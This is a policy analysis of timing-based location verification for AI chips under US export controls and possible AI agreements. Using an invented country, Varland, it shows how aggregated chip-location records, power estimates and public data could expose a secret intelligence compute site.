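# Exposure of sensitive data centers and military compute sites through AI chip location verification

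## How an AI chip can prove where it is, and who would see the answer

Location verification lets the owner of an AI chip prove to someone else where the chip is, with protection against false answers. In most proposals, computers at known places send the chip a message and time its reply. American lawmakers want it chiefly to combat smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has no reliable way to see where a chip goes after it leaves the country. Some researchers also hope that rival states could use location verification to check each other under a future agreement on AI. Both uses would give someone information about where a state keeps its computing power, some of which is used by armies and intelligence services.

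Varland, an invented country, has bought 40,000 AI chips from an American company and agreed to prove that all of them are still in Varland. Commercial data centers, whose addresses anyone can look up, hold 34,000. The other 6,000 are in a building that public records list as a weather service archive, where the intelligence agency uses them to sift intercepted messages. If Varland proves the position of all 40,000, whoever checks the proofs may notice 6,000 chips in an area with no known data center. If Varland leaves those 6,000 out, the checker sees the same shortfall that smuggling them would produce.

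The archive is a sensitive site, meaning a facility whose existence, location, size or purpose a state wants to keep from rivals. How much Varland loses by answering depends on what its rivals already know. They may have identified the building years ago from a new power line and a row of cooling units. The loss that matters is the added exposure, which is whatever a rival learns from location verification that it could not readily learn by other means.

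### Chips, signatures and clocks

An AI chip is a processor built to do the huge number of simultaneous calculations needed to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Operators connect thousands of them with fast links to form a cluster, which can work on one model as a single machine.

A chip has to prove which chip it is before it can prove where it is. It does this by attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of its identity or state. The chip holds a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an introductory study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares this with the registers that mobile networks keep. A phone transmits its unique number when it joins a network, and the network rejects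 it if that number has been reported stolen. Modern GPUs already support attestation, as Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

The other ingredient is a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. A check then runs as follows.

1. The landmark server picks a fresh random number, sends it to the chip as a challenge and starts its clock. Nobody could know the number in advance, so nobody can have the reply ready.
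2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops its clock and checks the signature. The interval is the round-trip time.
4. The verifier, meaning whoever receives and judges the proof, converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

If a signal's round trip takes time *t* and its highest possible speed is *v*, the chip is at most *v* × *t* / 2 away. Suppose a landmark server in Varland's capital gets a valid reply from the weather archive after 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the signal went at most 1,200 kilometers there and back, and the chip is within 600 kilometers of the capital. Light is about a third slower in glass fiber, which lowers the limit to 400 kilometers. If the nearest forbidden country is 700 kilometers from the capital, the chip is not in it.

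Congestion and roundabout routes make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing makes it look nearer, because no reply can travel faster than light. A slow reply therefore proves very little. To show that a chip is outside a forbidden country, the verifier has to show that it is close to a landmark server elsewhere, so even this minimal proof reveals a little about where the chip is. Each reply places the chip within a circle around the server that received it, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. The size of the overlap is the location resolution of the check.

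### Why timing is the preferred method

IAPS sorts the available methods into three families. In the first, the chip works out its own position from outside signals and reports it, as a phone does with GPS. This is accurate to a few meters under good conditions, but GPS signals are easy to fake and often do not reach the inside of a data center. The second family uses nearby cell towers, wifi routers, or the internet address from which the chip connects. These can place a device within a few city blocks, but they depend on infrastructure the verifier does not control, and the radio versions would typically need an antenna on the chip.

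Timing, the third family, locates a chip far less precisely. IAPS still recommends it because the signed reply and the speed of light are both hard to fake, and because existing chips can probably do it with new software alone. However, IAPS thinks a technically advanced state could defeat it. Timing is the hardest method to cheat and also reveals the least about a building's address. This helps Varland, although IAPS did not recommend timing to protect anyone's secrets.

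How much location verification reveals depends partly on money. IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives a similar figure for the software update alone and adds $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers. That network does not exist yet. A denser network would catch more smuggling, but it would also narrow down the location of every cluster that responds.

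### Four questions a check can answer

People who argue about location verification often have different questions in mind, and answering some of them would expose the chip's owner much more than answering others.

The easiest question to answer is whether a chip is outside a forbidden place. IAPS treats this anti-smuggling question separately from the general problem of finding a chip, and considers the method for answering it close to ready for use. Varland could answer it for all 40,000 chips by having them reply quickly to one or two servers. The result is only a yes or no, but the reply times used to reach it contain more information.

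A verifier may instead check whether a chip is at its declared location. This requires a chip registry, which lists individual chips, their owners and their declared locations. Most of the disclosure happens before any server sends a challenge, because Varland must first enter the archive, or a cover address for it, in the registry. The timing only confirms or contradicts that entry. A rival trying to find the archive would do better to steal the registry than to study the timings.

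Finding a chip without a declared location takes many more landmarks than checking a declared one, and it raises technical problems that IAPS considers unresolved. One benefit IAPS expects is that regulators could detect large groups of active chips in a region, infer that someone may be training an AI model there, and roughly estimate the model's size. Regulators worried about undeclared training runs would want location verification for this purpose, but Varland's intelligence agency would call the same capability a threat.

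Finally, a verifier can check whether a chip has moved by recording its usual round-trip times and watching for a jump. A jump may only mean that a network company has rerouted traffic, so it is just a reason to look further. Still, if 2,000 of Varland's commercial chips shift their timings in the same week and settle into the pattern of the archive's 6,000, the verifier learns that the unnamed installation is growing, without needing its address.

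IAPS would treat a chip's failure to answer a location check as suspicious. CSIS objects that large operators rarely run all their chips at once, that many data centers sit behind firewalls, and that some clusters are air-gapped, meaning they have no link to outside networks. Silence therefore does not prove diversion, but a verifier who cannot tell an air-gapped intelligence cluster from a smuggled shipment has good reason to ask about both. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes using timing as a first line of detection and requesting video or on-site inspections when something looks odd. A cluster that stays silent to protect its secrets could therefore prompt an inspection.

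IAPS says early in its study that location verification mechanisms allow no invasive, unilateral monitoring and only let owners make claims that others can verify. This is a fair description of the technique, since a chip that does not reply reveals nothing, but it is less reassuring once a seller or a law makes replying a condition of getting chips.

### Who ends up with the answers

Avellar and Grunewald consider three candidates to carry out the checks for export controls. The first is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that enforces those controls. The second is the exporting company, acting voluntarily or because BIS requires it. The third is an independent auditor accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet. They lean toward private companies and auditors working alongside BIS, because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology.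 This arrangement makes administrative sense, but it would spread location data across several private firms, each with its own security.

The companies that run the landmark servers, which IAPS notes are typically cloud providers or telecommunications firms, can also in principle see the servers' timings. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism could obtain location data from chips in American government and military systems, since the same products are sold at home and abroad. This objection is weaker if the scheme is software-only, because American users could choose not to install it, and stronger if the function is built into every chip.

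Avellar and Grunewald rate timing checks as "not invasive" and on-site inspections as "invasive". These ratings describe how much access each check requires. A timing check uses a landmark server, so no inspector has to enter the building, which is a real advantage for a secretive owner. The ratings are a poor guide to what the verifier learns.

BIS already learns quantities and end users from export license applications and shipping records, and foreign data centers with a special pre-approved status must keep inventories and report twice a year. For most other buyers, Avellar and Grunewald point out, the records show the total shipped in the past, not what is on site today. If Varland bought its chips under license, the American government already knows that it has 40,000, but location verification would also show where the 6,000 are now.

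All of this assumes export controls, where a seller's government questions a buyer. Varland, as the buyer, can refuse to answer but risks getting no more chips, and it has something to gain by agreeing. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, expect that trustworthy location reports could spare countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries from wider export bans. The main question is the easier one, whether the chips have been diverted to a forbidden country. The checks don't cover the exporter's own clusters at home.

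An agreement between rivals would work differently. Suppose that Varland and a hostile neighbor agree to cap the computing power that either may use to train a single model. Each would then have to satisfy the other that it is complying. Most of the chips would be at home, where they are supposed to be, so proof that they are outside some third country would be no use. Each side would want to know how many chips the other has, whether they are all accounted for, and perhaps how many are in one place. A suspicious neighbor would be least willing to leave out the military and intelligence clusters. The proofs would go to the neighbor or to an international body in which it has a say.

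O'Gara and colleagues see a benefit in such checks because a state that suspects its rival of cheating will race ahead, and verified compliance could remove its reason to do so. They also warn that such hardware could increase government surveillance, and call for rules on who may see the information and act on it. Avellar and Grunewald hope that export enforcement will serve as a trial run for checks under international agreements. The servers, signatures and clocks would probably carry over well, but the rules about who sees the data would need rewriting, because export-control schemes are based on the assumption that the buyer can accept the American government knowing where its chips are.

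### From optional software to a condition for some customers

Nvidia already operates a tool that reports chip locations. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, opt-in software that customers use to monitor the performance of their chips across data centers. According to the Spanish-language news site Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country the chips were in, but did not say whether it would help combat smuggling.

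On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for some customers, namely cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI computing (neoclouds). Nvidia will use it to verify which chips they have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement covers "some" such providers and that the tool already runs on more than 100,000 data center GPUs, by Nvidia's count. Nvidia named no customers, but Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*, suggests that the requirement could affect Australia's IREN and the Dutch-based Nebius. Nvidia will also check customer sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*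 points out that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

The change affects exposure because neoclouds rent out their machines. If a defense ministry rents a few thousand chips from one, the provider would report those chips with its others. The report need not name the ministry, but a foreign company would still hold the location of hardware the ministry uses and would give it to American officials on request.

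### The Chip Security Act

Congress may go further and write location checks into law. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring location verification on advanced chips. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton had already introduced, would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. License holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place in the license application, or with another user. The Secretary could also keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. The bill's only provision on secrecy is an instruction to "prioritize confidentiality", which applies only to a second round of mechanisms that might follow.

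Representative Bill Huizenga, the sponsor of the House bill, offered a much longer version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. That version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), requires less of the chip. The mechanism has to show whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a destination of concern, which is close to the easiest of the four questions to answer, and on-site audits or regular attestations by a reliable company can replace timing by landmark servers. The section does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or hardware changes, or to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States.

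However, the Secretary's power to keep records grew. The Secretary could still list the location and end user of every exported chip, and could now demand the necessary information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security. Cotton's text had covered only license holders. The final rule may also require a report to BIS if a mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip is still where it is legally allowed to be, and this would apply to Varland's silent archive.

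The amendment does more to protect confidentiality than its predecessor. It directs the Secretary to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when designing later mechanisms, to seek comment on how companies and agencies should share the data securely, and to allow flexibility for countries with strict data laws. It also applies section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, which shields licensing information and similar material from public release unless the Secretary finds that disclosure is in the national interest. These rules would keep the record from journalists and competitors, but they would do much less for a foreign government worried about the United States itself.

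The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had opposed it that month as untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's people told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do location verification, Infobae reports. Nvidia has not confirmed this. At a Senate hearing on December 3, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

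As of early December 2026, the bill is not law. Its most likely route is the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Senate's version already includes it, while Infobae says inclusion is still under consideration. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were circulating revised wording at the end of November and that the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. The Trump administration had given no endorsement by mid-November.

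If the record-keeping power survives, it could also apply to chips in China, because it covers exports to any foreign country. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the chip that the American government had agreed to let it sell there. A companion bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. But if licensed sales went ahead under the act as Huizenga drafted it, the American government could keep a list of where those chips were in China and who was using them, without a treaty or any Chinese right to ask for the same information in return.

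## How precisely timing and radio signals can locate a facility

How much a list of chip locations reveals depends on the size of the area given for each chip. A rival would learn almost nothing about the weather archive's location from "somewhere in Varland," but a circle 2 kilometers wide would be nearly as useful as an address. When timing is used to locate a chip, the size of that area, called the location resolution, depends on how quickly the chip's reply comes back and where the landmark servers are.

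### From milliseconds to kilometers

Light travels about 200 kilometers through glass fiber in a millisecond, so a chip with a round-trip time of *t* milliseconds is within 100*t* kilometers of the landmark server. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (Ye, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to ordinary computers. IAPS uses an equivalent rule of 200 kilometers per millisecond of one-way travel.

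Radio and laser signals can travel at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit to 150*t* kilometers. This looser limit is safer for a suspicious verifier but much less useful. After some experiments with real timings, IAPS guessed that a verifier using it would often be unable to confirm the location of a chip that was where it should be, perhaps more than half the time.

| Round-trip time | Radius (fiber) | Area (fiber) | Radius (vacuum) | Area (vacuum) |
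| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 ms | 20 km | 1,260 sq km | 30 km | 2,830 sq km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 31,400 sq km | 150 km | 70,700 sq km |
| 4 ms | 400 km | 503,000 sq km | 600 km | 1,131,000 sq km |

The area to search grows with the square of the reply time, so a reply that arrives in a fifth of the time cuts that area to a twenty-fifth.

A single reply gives neither a direction nor a minimum distance. The archive's 4-millisecond reply to the server in the capital could have come from a building 390 kilometers away or from one across the street.

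### Three circles around the archive

More landmarks supply the missing direction. Suppose Varland has three landmark servers, each 150 kilometers from the other two, and the archive is in the middle, about 87 kilometers from each. All three get a reply in 1 millisecond, so the verifier draws a circle with a radius of 100 kilometers around each server. Each circle covers 31,400 square kilometers, slightly more than Belgium, but the chip has to be inside all three. The circles overlap only in a bulging triangle of about 830 square kilometers, a little larger than New York City, and no part of it is more than 23 kilometers from the archive. A single landmark close enough to get a reply in 0.2 milliseconds would locate the chip almost as precisely.

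This example is favorable to the method, because a signal that covers 87 kilometers and back in 1 millisecond has taken an almost straight cable. In earlier research cited by Ye and colleagues, signals covered the straight-line distance between two computers at no more than four-ninths of the speed of light on all but 0.04 percent of the paths measured. At that speed, the archive's replies would take 1.3 milliseconds instead of 1. The circles would then have a radius of 130 kilometers and overlap across about 7,800 square kilometers, nine times the original area. Using the speed of light in a vacuum as the limit gives an even larger area, about 15,900 square kilometers, even with the original 1-millisecond replies.

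An observer can recover the lost precision by assuming that signals travel at the slower, more typical speed. A 1.3-millisecond reply then gives a radius of 87 kilometers, and the three circles meet at a single point, the archive. With real timings, the circles never meet this exactly, and if one path is faster than assumed, its circle will be too small to include the chip.

Ye and colleagues had this problem when they set their limits from the delays between their own 42 servers. For 11 percent of the computers they tried to locate, the circles had no area in common. This typically happened because a path was faster than any they had used for calibration, or because several machines in different places shared one internet address. The failure rate rose from 7 percent with three or four servers to 36 percent with twenty or more, because each additional circle adds another chance that one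 is too small.

A verifier who may have to accuse a buyer of smuggling needs to use the physical limit on how far away the chip could be, because that limit never excludes the chip's true position. A foreign intelligence service with the same timings could settle for the most likely position, even if it was wrong fairly often. The official resolution of a check therefore understates how precisely the timings could locate a facility.

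### Detours, queues and patience

Internet traffic follows the commercial arrangements between network companies, so it can take an indirect route. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that passes through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, traveling 11,050 kilometers between cities 7,500 kilometers apart. It also reports that the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than from Seoul to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. *GeoFINDR* (Ider and Laurent, 2025), a study of how to check the location of cloud computers, found that machines with a round-trip time of about 20 milliseconds were anywhere from 250 to 1,100 kilometers apart, whereas the fiber rule would allow up to 2,000.

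Messages also wait in queues at busy routers, and every machine needs time to process them. An AI chip has to sign the challenge before it can reply, and each tenth of a millisecond of signing adds 10 kilometers to the radius unless the verifier knows the signing time and subtracts it.

Queueing delay varies, so the verifier can remove most of it by repeating the measurement. In *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*, Marques and Gasser (2026) keep only the fastest of each day's replies between the same two points. Discarding the slower replies is sound because every reply gives a valid upper limit on the distance, and the fastest gives the tightest limit.

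*Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019) describes how much repeating the timing measurements can help. In its scheme, three servers decide whether a device is inside the triangle between them. They cannot tell where in the triangle it is, so the resolution is the size of the triangle. The experiment used 77 computers in North America and 34 triangles, the smallest of which had the same area as a circle with a radius of 100 kilometers. After 10 rounds of timing, the servers wrongly accepted 2.1 percent of the computers and wrongly rejected 4.1 percent, excluding those near a triangle's edge. After 100 rounds, these rates fell to 1.1 and 2.0 percent, and 600 rounds hardly improved them further.

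Location checks for export control would continue for years. If the archive's chips replied once an hour, the verifier would have 8,760 timings per chip after a year and would need only one that wasn't delayed by network queues. The location estimate could therefore become more precise without anyone installing another server or telling Varland.

But repeating the measurements cannot remove the delay added by an indirect cable route. Suppose instead that the archive's only connection to the internet is a 60-kilometer cable to an exchange in the capital. Every reply to a landmark beyond the exchange must first travel those 60 kilometers, so the circle around each of these landmarks will include everywhere within 60 kilometers of the exchange. However many such landmarks the verifier adds, the circles will still overlap across at least 11,300 square kilometers. To prove a narrower location,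 the verifier needs a landmark on the archive's side of the exchange. An isolated site with one long cable is therefore harder to locate precisely than a commercial data center in a city with many network connections.

### Measured accuracy

In 2024, IAPS estimated that timing can determine location to within roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on method and conditions. It also cited 2023 research with a median error under 10 kilometers where landmark coverage was excellent. Later measurements mostly confirm this range and show why it is so wide.

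The most relevant measurements come from *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), a preprint that tests whether customers can check the location of GPUs they rent. It used RIPE Atlas, a public network of more than 14,000 small measuring devices. 168 of these devices placed one machine, with an Nvidia B200 chip, within 44 kilometers of the data center the provider had named. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was at most 79 kilometers from it. A second machine, with an older V100 chip, was placed only within 270 kilometers of its declared site, using 167 devices. The reply to the nearest useful device showed only that this machine was within 298 kilometers of it.

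In a separate test, Alpay and Alpay used only 30 landmarks, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometers. The test ruled out 9 of 11 false locations, including Tokyo and New York, but could not tell Sofia from Reykjavik. Together, the three results suggest that one nearby landmark helps a verifier far more than dozens of distant ones.

Ye and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They timed connections between servers in 29 countries and computers that scan the internet for open connections. When a scanner had contacted three or four of the servers, the median area where it could be was as large as a circle with a radius of 7,442 kilometers. The radius fell to 1,039 kilometers with 10 to 19 servers and to 427 kilometers with 20 or more. Only 39 percent of that last group had a radius of 250 kilometers or less. A worldwide network with one or two landmarks per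 country would probably perform about this well, which is good enough for many smuggling cases but nearly useless for finding a particular building.

Other studies report smaller errors by estimating the most likely position instead of proving an outer limit. Ider and Laurent look for landmarks whose delays resemble those of the target and take a weighted center of their positions. They report an average error of 22.6 kilometers, compared with a median of 166 for an early method and an average of 88.5 for one of its successors. However, they tested the method on one computer on a campus 25 kilometers south of Paris, so a guess of "Paris" would have been off by about the same distance.

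*Locating and Enumerating Anycast* (2026) uses an even more accurate technique. It looks for routers along the message's path whose round-trip times are within 3 milliseconds of the target's, and assumes that they are near the target. An earlier evaluation found a median error of 10.1 kilometers. By the fiber rule, a difference of 3 milliseconds could mean 300 kilometers, so the method is probably this accurate in large part because network equipment clusters in cities. It would be less reliable for an archive in the countryside, which it would tend to place in the nearest town with a large exchange.

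All of these results depend on knowing where the landmarks are. Izhikevich, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations*, estimate that at least 2 percent of RIPE Atlas devices were not where their operators had reported, in data that now run to April 2026. Alpay and Alpay found one such device, which recorded a reply in under a millisecond even though its reported location was much too far away for that. They had to discard it to get a consistent result from the other 168 circles. A treaty body or a chip company could avoid most such errors by running its own servers.

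None of these studies timed a signed reply from an AI chip. Alpay and Alpay timed the network connection of the computer that held the chip, and that connection doesn't have to wait for a signature. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the full check has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips, but they don't give its accuracy. An owner can also manipulate the replies, so the published figures describe what a verifier could learn about an owner who cooperates. If Varland is honest, a verifier can reasonably expect to locate a facility to within a few tens of kilometers if the landmarks are dense, and to within hundreds or thousands of kilometers if they are not.

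### Satellites, radio and address lookups

Satellite and radio methods would locate a facility much more precisely. IAPS puts the accuracy of GPS at about 3 to 100 meters, and that of methods based on cell towers or wifi at about 50 to 500 meters in most urban areas. A circle with a radius of 500 meters covers 0.8 square kilometers, about 1/400 of the area of a circle with a 10-kilometer radius. Anyone with a map could check every building in the smaller circle.

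These methods depend on signals that may not be available. Mike Borza, a security technologist at the chip-design company Synopsys, points out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that radio positioning requires a map of fixed transmitters. He considers the wifi map that Google made some years ago quite obsolete. A rural site with few transmitters nearby would also be harder to locate than the urban figures suggest. But if a future agreement or export license required antennas on chips, the resolution would improve from a district to a building, and little of what follows about the imprecision of timing would apply.

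Commercial databases that match internet addresses to locations can give answers that look precise but are badly wrong. Marques and Gasser checked four of them against delays measured by RIPE Atlas. On June 30, 2026, between 2.3 and 10.6 percent of the locations for IPv4 addresses, the older type, were impossible because replies came back too fast to have traveled that far. For the newer IPv6 addresses, the figure was between 15.2 and 29.5 percent. IPinfo, which employs both researchers, had the best results for both types. Ye and colleagues tested two of the same databases on 113,655 addresses and found that at least one of the two had put 6 percent of them in impossible places. A location that passes this test may still be wrong, because a slow reply could have come from anywhere within a very large area.

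Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software also uses timing. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report, says the software measures delays to Nvidia's own servers and is about as accurate as other internet-based services. That comparison is too vague to show how precisely the software can locate a facility.

### Whether timing is imprecise by nature

Supporters of location verification often present its imprecision as a safeguard. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, says in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that a timing system would not reveal what a customer does with a chip, "not even where exactly the chip is". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes location tracking by ping as "relatively low precision". Scott Best of the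 chip company Rambus says in Semiconductor Engineering that he expects authenticated timing to let a chip determine, to a limited degree, that it is in North America and not in northeast Asia.

With few landmarks, timing gives only a rough location. IAPS works through a case in which a chip in Tokyo replies to a landmark in Osaka after about 9.3 milliseconds. That delay means the chip is within 933 kilometers of Osaka, although the two cities are only about 400 kilometers apart. The result shows that the chip is not in China, but the circle covers most of Japan and South Korea, so it would do little to expose a secret cluster in Tokyo.

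However, the method does not limit how many landmarks there are or how close they can be. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes secure processors that would enforce rules on AI chips, calls the measurement typically very imprecise and relatively good for privacy, but adds that the precision can be very high if the landmark is very close. It also suggests that one of these secure devices could serve as the landmark for another. Every data center that joined such a scheme could then help to locate its neighbors.

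Some verifiers will also need finer measurements because the chips they check are near a forbidden country. The nearest forbidden country is 700 kilometers from Varland's capital, so any reply to the capital within 7 milliseconds shows that a chip is outside forbidden territory. Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 kilometers from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1 millisecond. IAPS proposes a handful of landmarks for each distant continent, but as many as one per major city in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe. States close to China or Russia would have to disclose the most, and their military sites are also the ones those two countries are most likely to be trying to find.

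In its study, IAPS estimates that catching smugglers would take several dozen landmarks at most, but it also sees clear advantages in making the resolution as fine as possible. It says that detecting large clusters would be impractical if the resolution were coarser than several kilometers. This may be too strict, since the combined responses of many chips can reveal a cluster that one chip's response would not. But a regulator who took the remark seriously would want the precision that Burga says timing lacks. IAPS also expects that large numbers of landmarks near places of interest would allow checks "perhaps even at the data center level". In a footnote, it concedes that there may be some drawbacks for chip owners' privacy and sensitive data.

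No published measurement has come close to locating an AI chip to within a few kilometers, and the archive's single cable shows why some sites would be hard to locate that precisely. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. IAPS tentatively estimates that a landmark server costs $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Twenty of them around one city would cost at most $60,000 to set up and $130,000 a year to run, which any intelligence service could afford.

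IPinfo already operates a dense network of more than 1,300 servers in over 600 cities and 170 countries. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), another study of location databases, uses measurements from those servers. The worldwide chip-verification network whose cost CSIS estimated would have 100 to 500 servers. Varland could negotiate for a sparse official network and still be exposed to a denser private one if someone learned the internet address from which the archive's chips reply.

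A firewall that blocks unsolicited probes would only partly protect the archive. More than half of the scanners that Ye and colleagues timed never answered a probe, but the servers could still time them because the scanners had opened the connection. A company's server could time a chip that regularly reports to it in the same way. If Varland wants to keep the archive's position vague, it has to control which servers the chips contact and where those servers are, because the method itself does not guarantee an imprecise estimate.

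## From single chip locations to a map of a state's compute

A verifier would hold records for tens of thousands of chips in Varland and would keep adding to each record for years. A single record from the weather archive is close to harmless, because it places one chip somewhere in an area the size of a large city. But 6,000 records that place 6,000 chips in the same area since the same month together reveal an installation, an effect known as aggregation.

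Individual location records can be easy to aggregate. In *Protecting U.S. National Security and U.S. Personnel from Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance*, Sherman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee about more than 3 billion phone locations that an American data broker had made available. Each entry recorded one phone's location at one moment, but together they showed 189 devices moving around inside a high-security German military installation and other phones traveling from American barracks to the buildings where their owners worked.

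### What the records reveal together

Chips in one building share cables, so their fastest replies to any landmark server take almost exactly the same time. A difference of 0.01 milliseconds corresponds to about a kilometer of fiber. If the reply times of 6,000 chips match that closely for several landmarks, the chips are very probably in one place. But two buildings at the ends of equally long cables from the same exchange would also look like one.

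The manufacturer also knows the model and buyer of each chip that replies. IAPS suggests that a chip registry might name the purchaser, and expects regulators to prefer to monitor groups of chips with the same purchaser or shipper rather than individual chips. A spy with a copy of the registry could group the chips in the same way.

The verifier also learns roughly when a site opened or grew from the date a batch of chips first replies. When chips move, it can link their new location to their earlier ones. Suppose the archive's first 1,000 chips had spent a year in a commercial data center where Varland's defense ministry openly rents space. Their move would suggest a link between the archive and the ministry, although no record names a user. If all 6,000 chips stopped replying on the same night, the verifier might not know whether the cause was a power failure, a shutdown or a decision to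 hide, but it would still have their last known location to investigate.

### Sixteen thousand chips in one place

Suppose that the intelligence agency buys another 10,000 chips and puts them in the archive. Varland now has 50,000 chips, all Nvidia H100s, and 16,000 of them are in the archive. A rival has obtained a copy of the records. Measurements from the three landmark servers around the archive place all 16,000 chips within the same 830 square kilometers, so the rival assumes they are at a single site and works out how much electricity that site needs.

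Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that a data center with 5,000 H100s requires about 6 megawatts. That is 1.2 kilowatts for each chip and the equipment around it, which gives:

16,000 chips × 1.2 kilowatts = 19,200 kilowatts, or about 19 megawatts

This is roughly what 17,600 American homes use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, gives a slightly lower figure, 10 megawatts of heat per 10,000 H100s, or 16 megawatts for the archive.

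Newer chips need more power. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute sizes data centers, multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.74 to get the power of all the computing equipment. That factor is based on a recent Nvidia server design. With it, 16,000 chips rated at 1.2 kilowatts each would need about 33 megawatts. Cooling and other losses could add another 40 percent at peak, for a total of 47 megawatts. The chip model, which the records include, therefore changes the power estimate by more than a factor of two.

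The rival now needs a list of buildings, and public lists of data centers are easy to find. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) compiles an inventory of 9,946 data centers worldwide from 14,939 web pages. Suppose a list like this shows two data centers in the 830 square kilometers around the archive. Both belong to a cloud company whose own chips are already in the records with different delays, so the rival looks for other buildings with a power connection of at least 19 megawatts. It finds a paper mill, a foundry, a refrigerated warehouse and the weather archive.

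Data centers draw power at a high, nearly constant rate day and night, and *How to Catch a GPU* suggests looking for this pattern in utility records. The rival rules out the mill and the foundry because they use much less power at weekends, and the warehouse because it has had the same cooling equipment for ten years. It settles on the archive because satellite photographs show new cooling units beside it in April, and 10,000 new chips sent their first replies in May.

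The timings only narrowed the search to 830 square kilometers. The rival found the site within that area by combining the number of chips and their arrival date with information anyone could collect. Coarser timing would have made the search longer but would not have stopped it. If the archive's single long cable had kept the area at 11,300 square kilometers, the rival might have had more than fifty buildings to consider, but it could have applied the same tests to each.

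Having more chips also improves the timing measurements. If each chip replies once an hour, one chip takes nearly two years to supply 16,000 timings, while 16,000 chips take an hour. The gain is smaller than the raw count, because congestion that delays one chip usually delays its neighbors at the same time.

Public researchers have already used a rough area to find a particular building. When Epoch AI's staff read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the new buildings with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The county covers nearly 2,000 square kilometers, more than twice the area around the archive. But the buildings were very large, Amazon had not disguised them, and the press had already reported them.

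### The fitness map that showed military bases

In 2018, an exercise app's aggregated data exposed military sites. Strava, which lets runners and cyclists record their routes by GPS, had published a world map on which well-used routes glowed. The map combined a billion activities, according to BetaNews' *Strava says military users should opt out of heatmap feature* (2018). WGBH (2018) reports that they took place from 2015 to September 2017. In January 2018, Nathan Ruser, a university student in Sydney, noticed that American bases were easy to identify on the map. Journalists then used it to examine bases they knew about, and Fortune (2018) reports that they also identified some that were not common knowledge.

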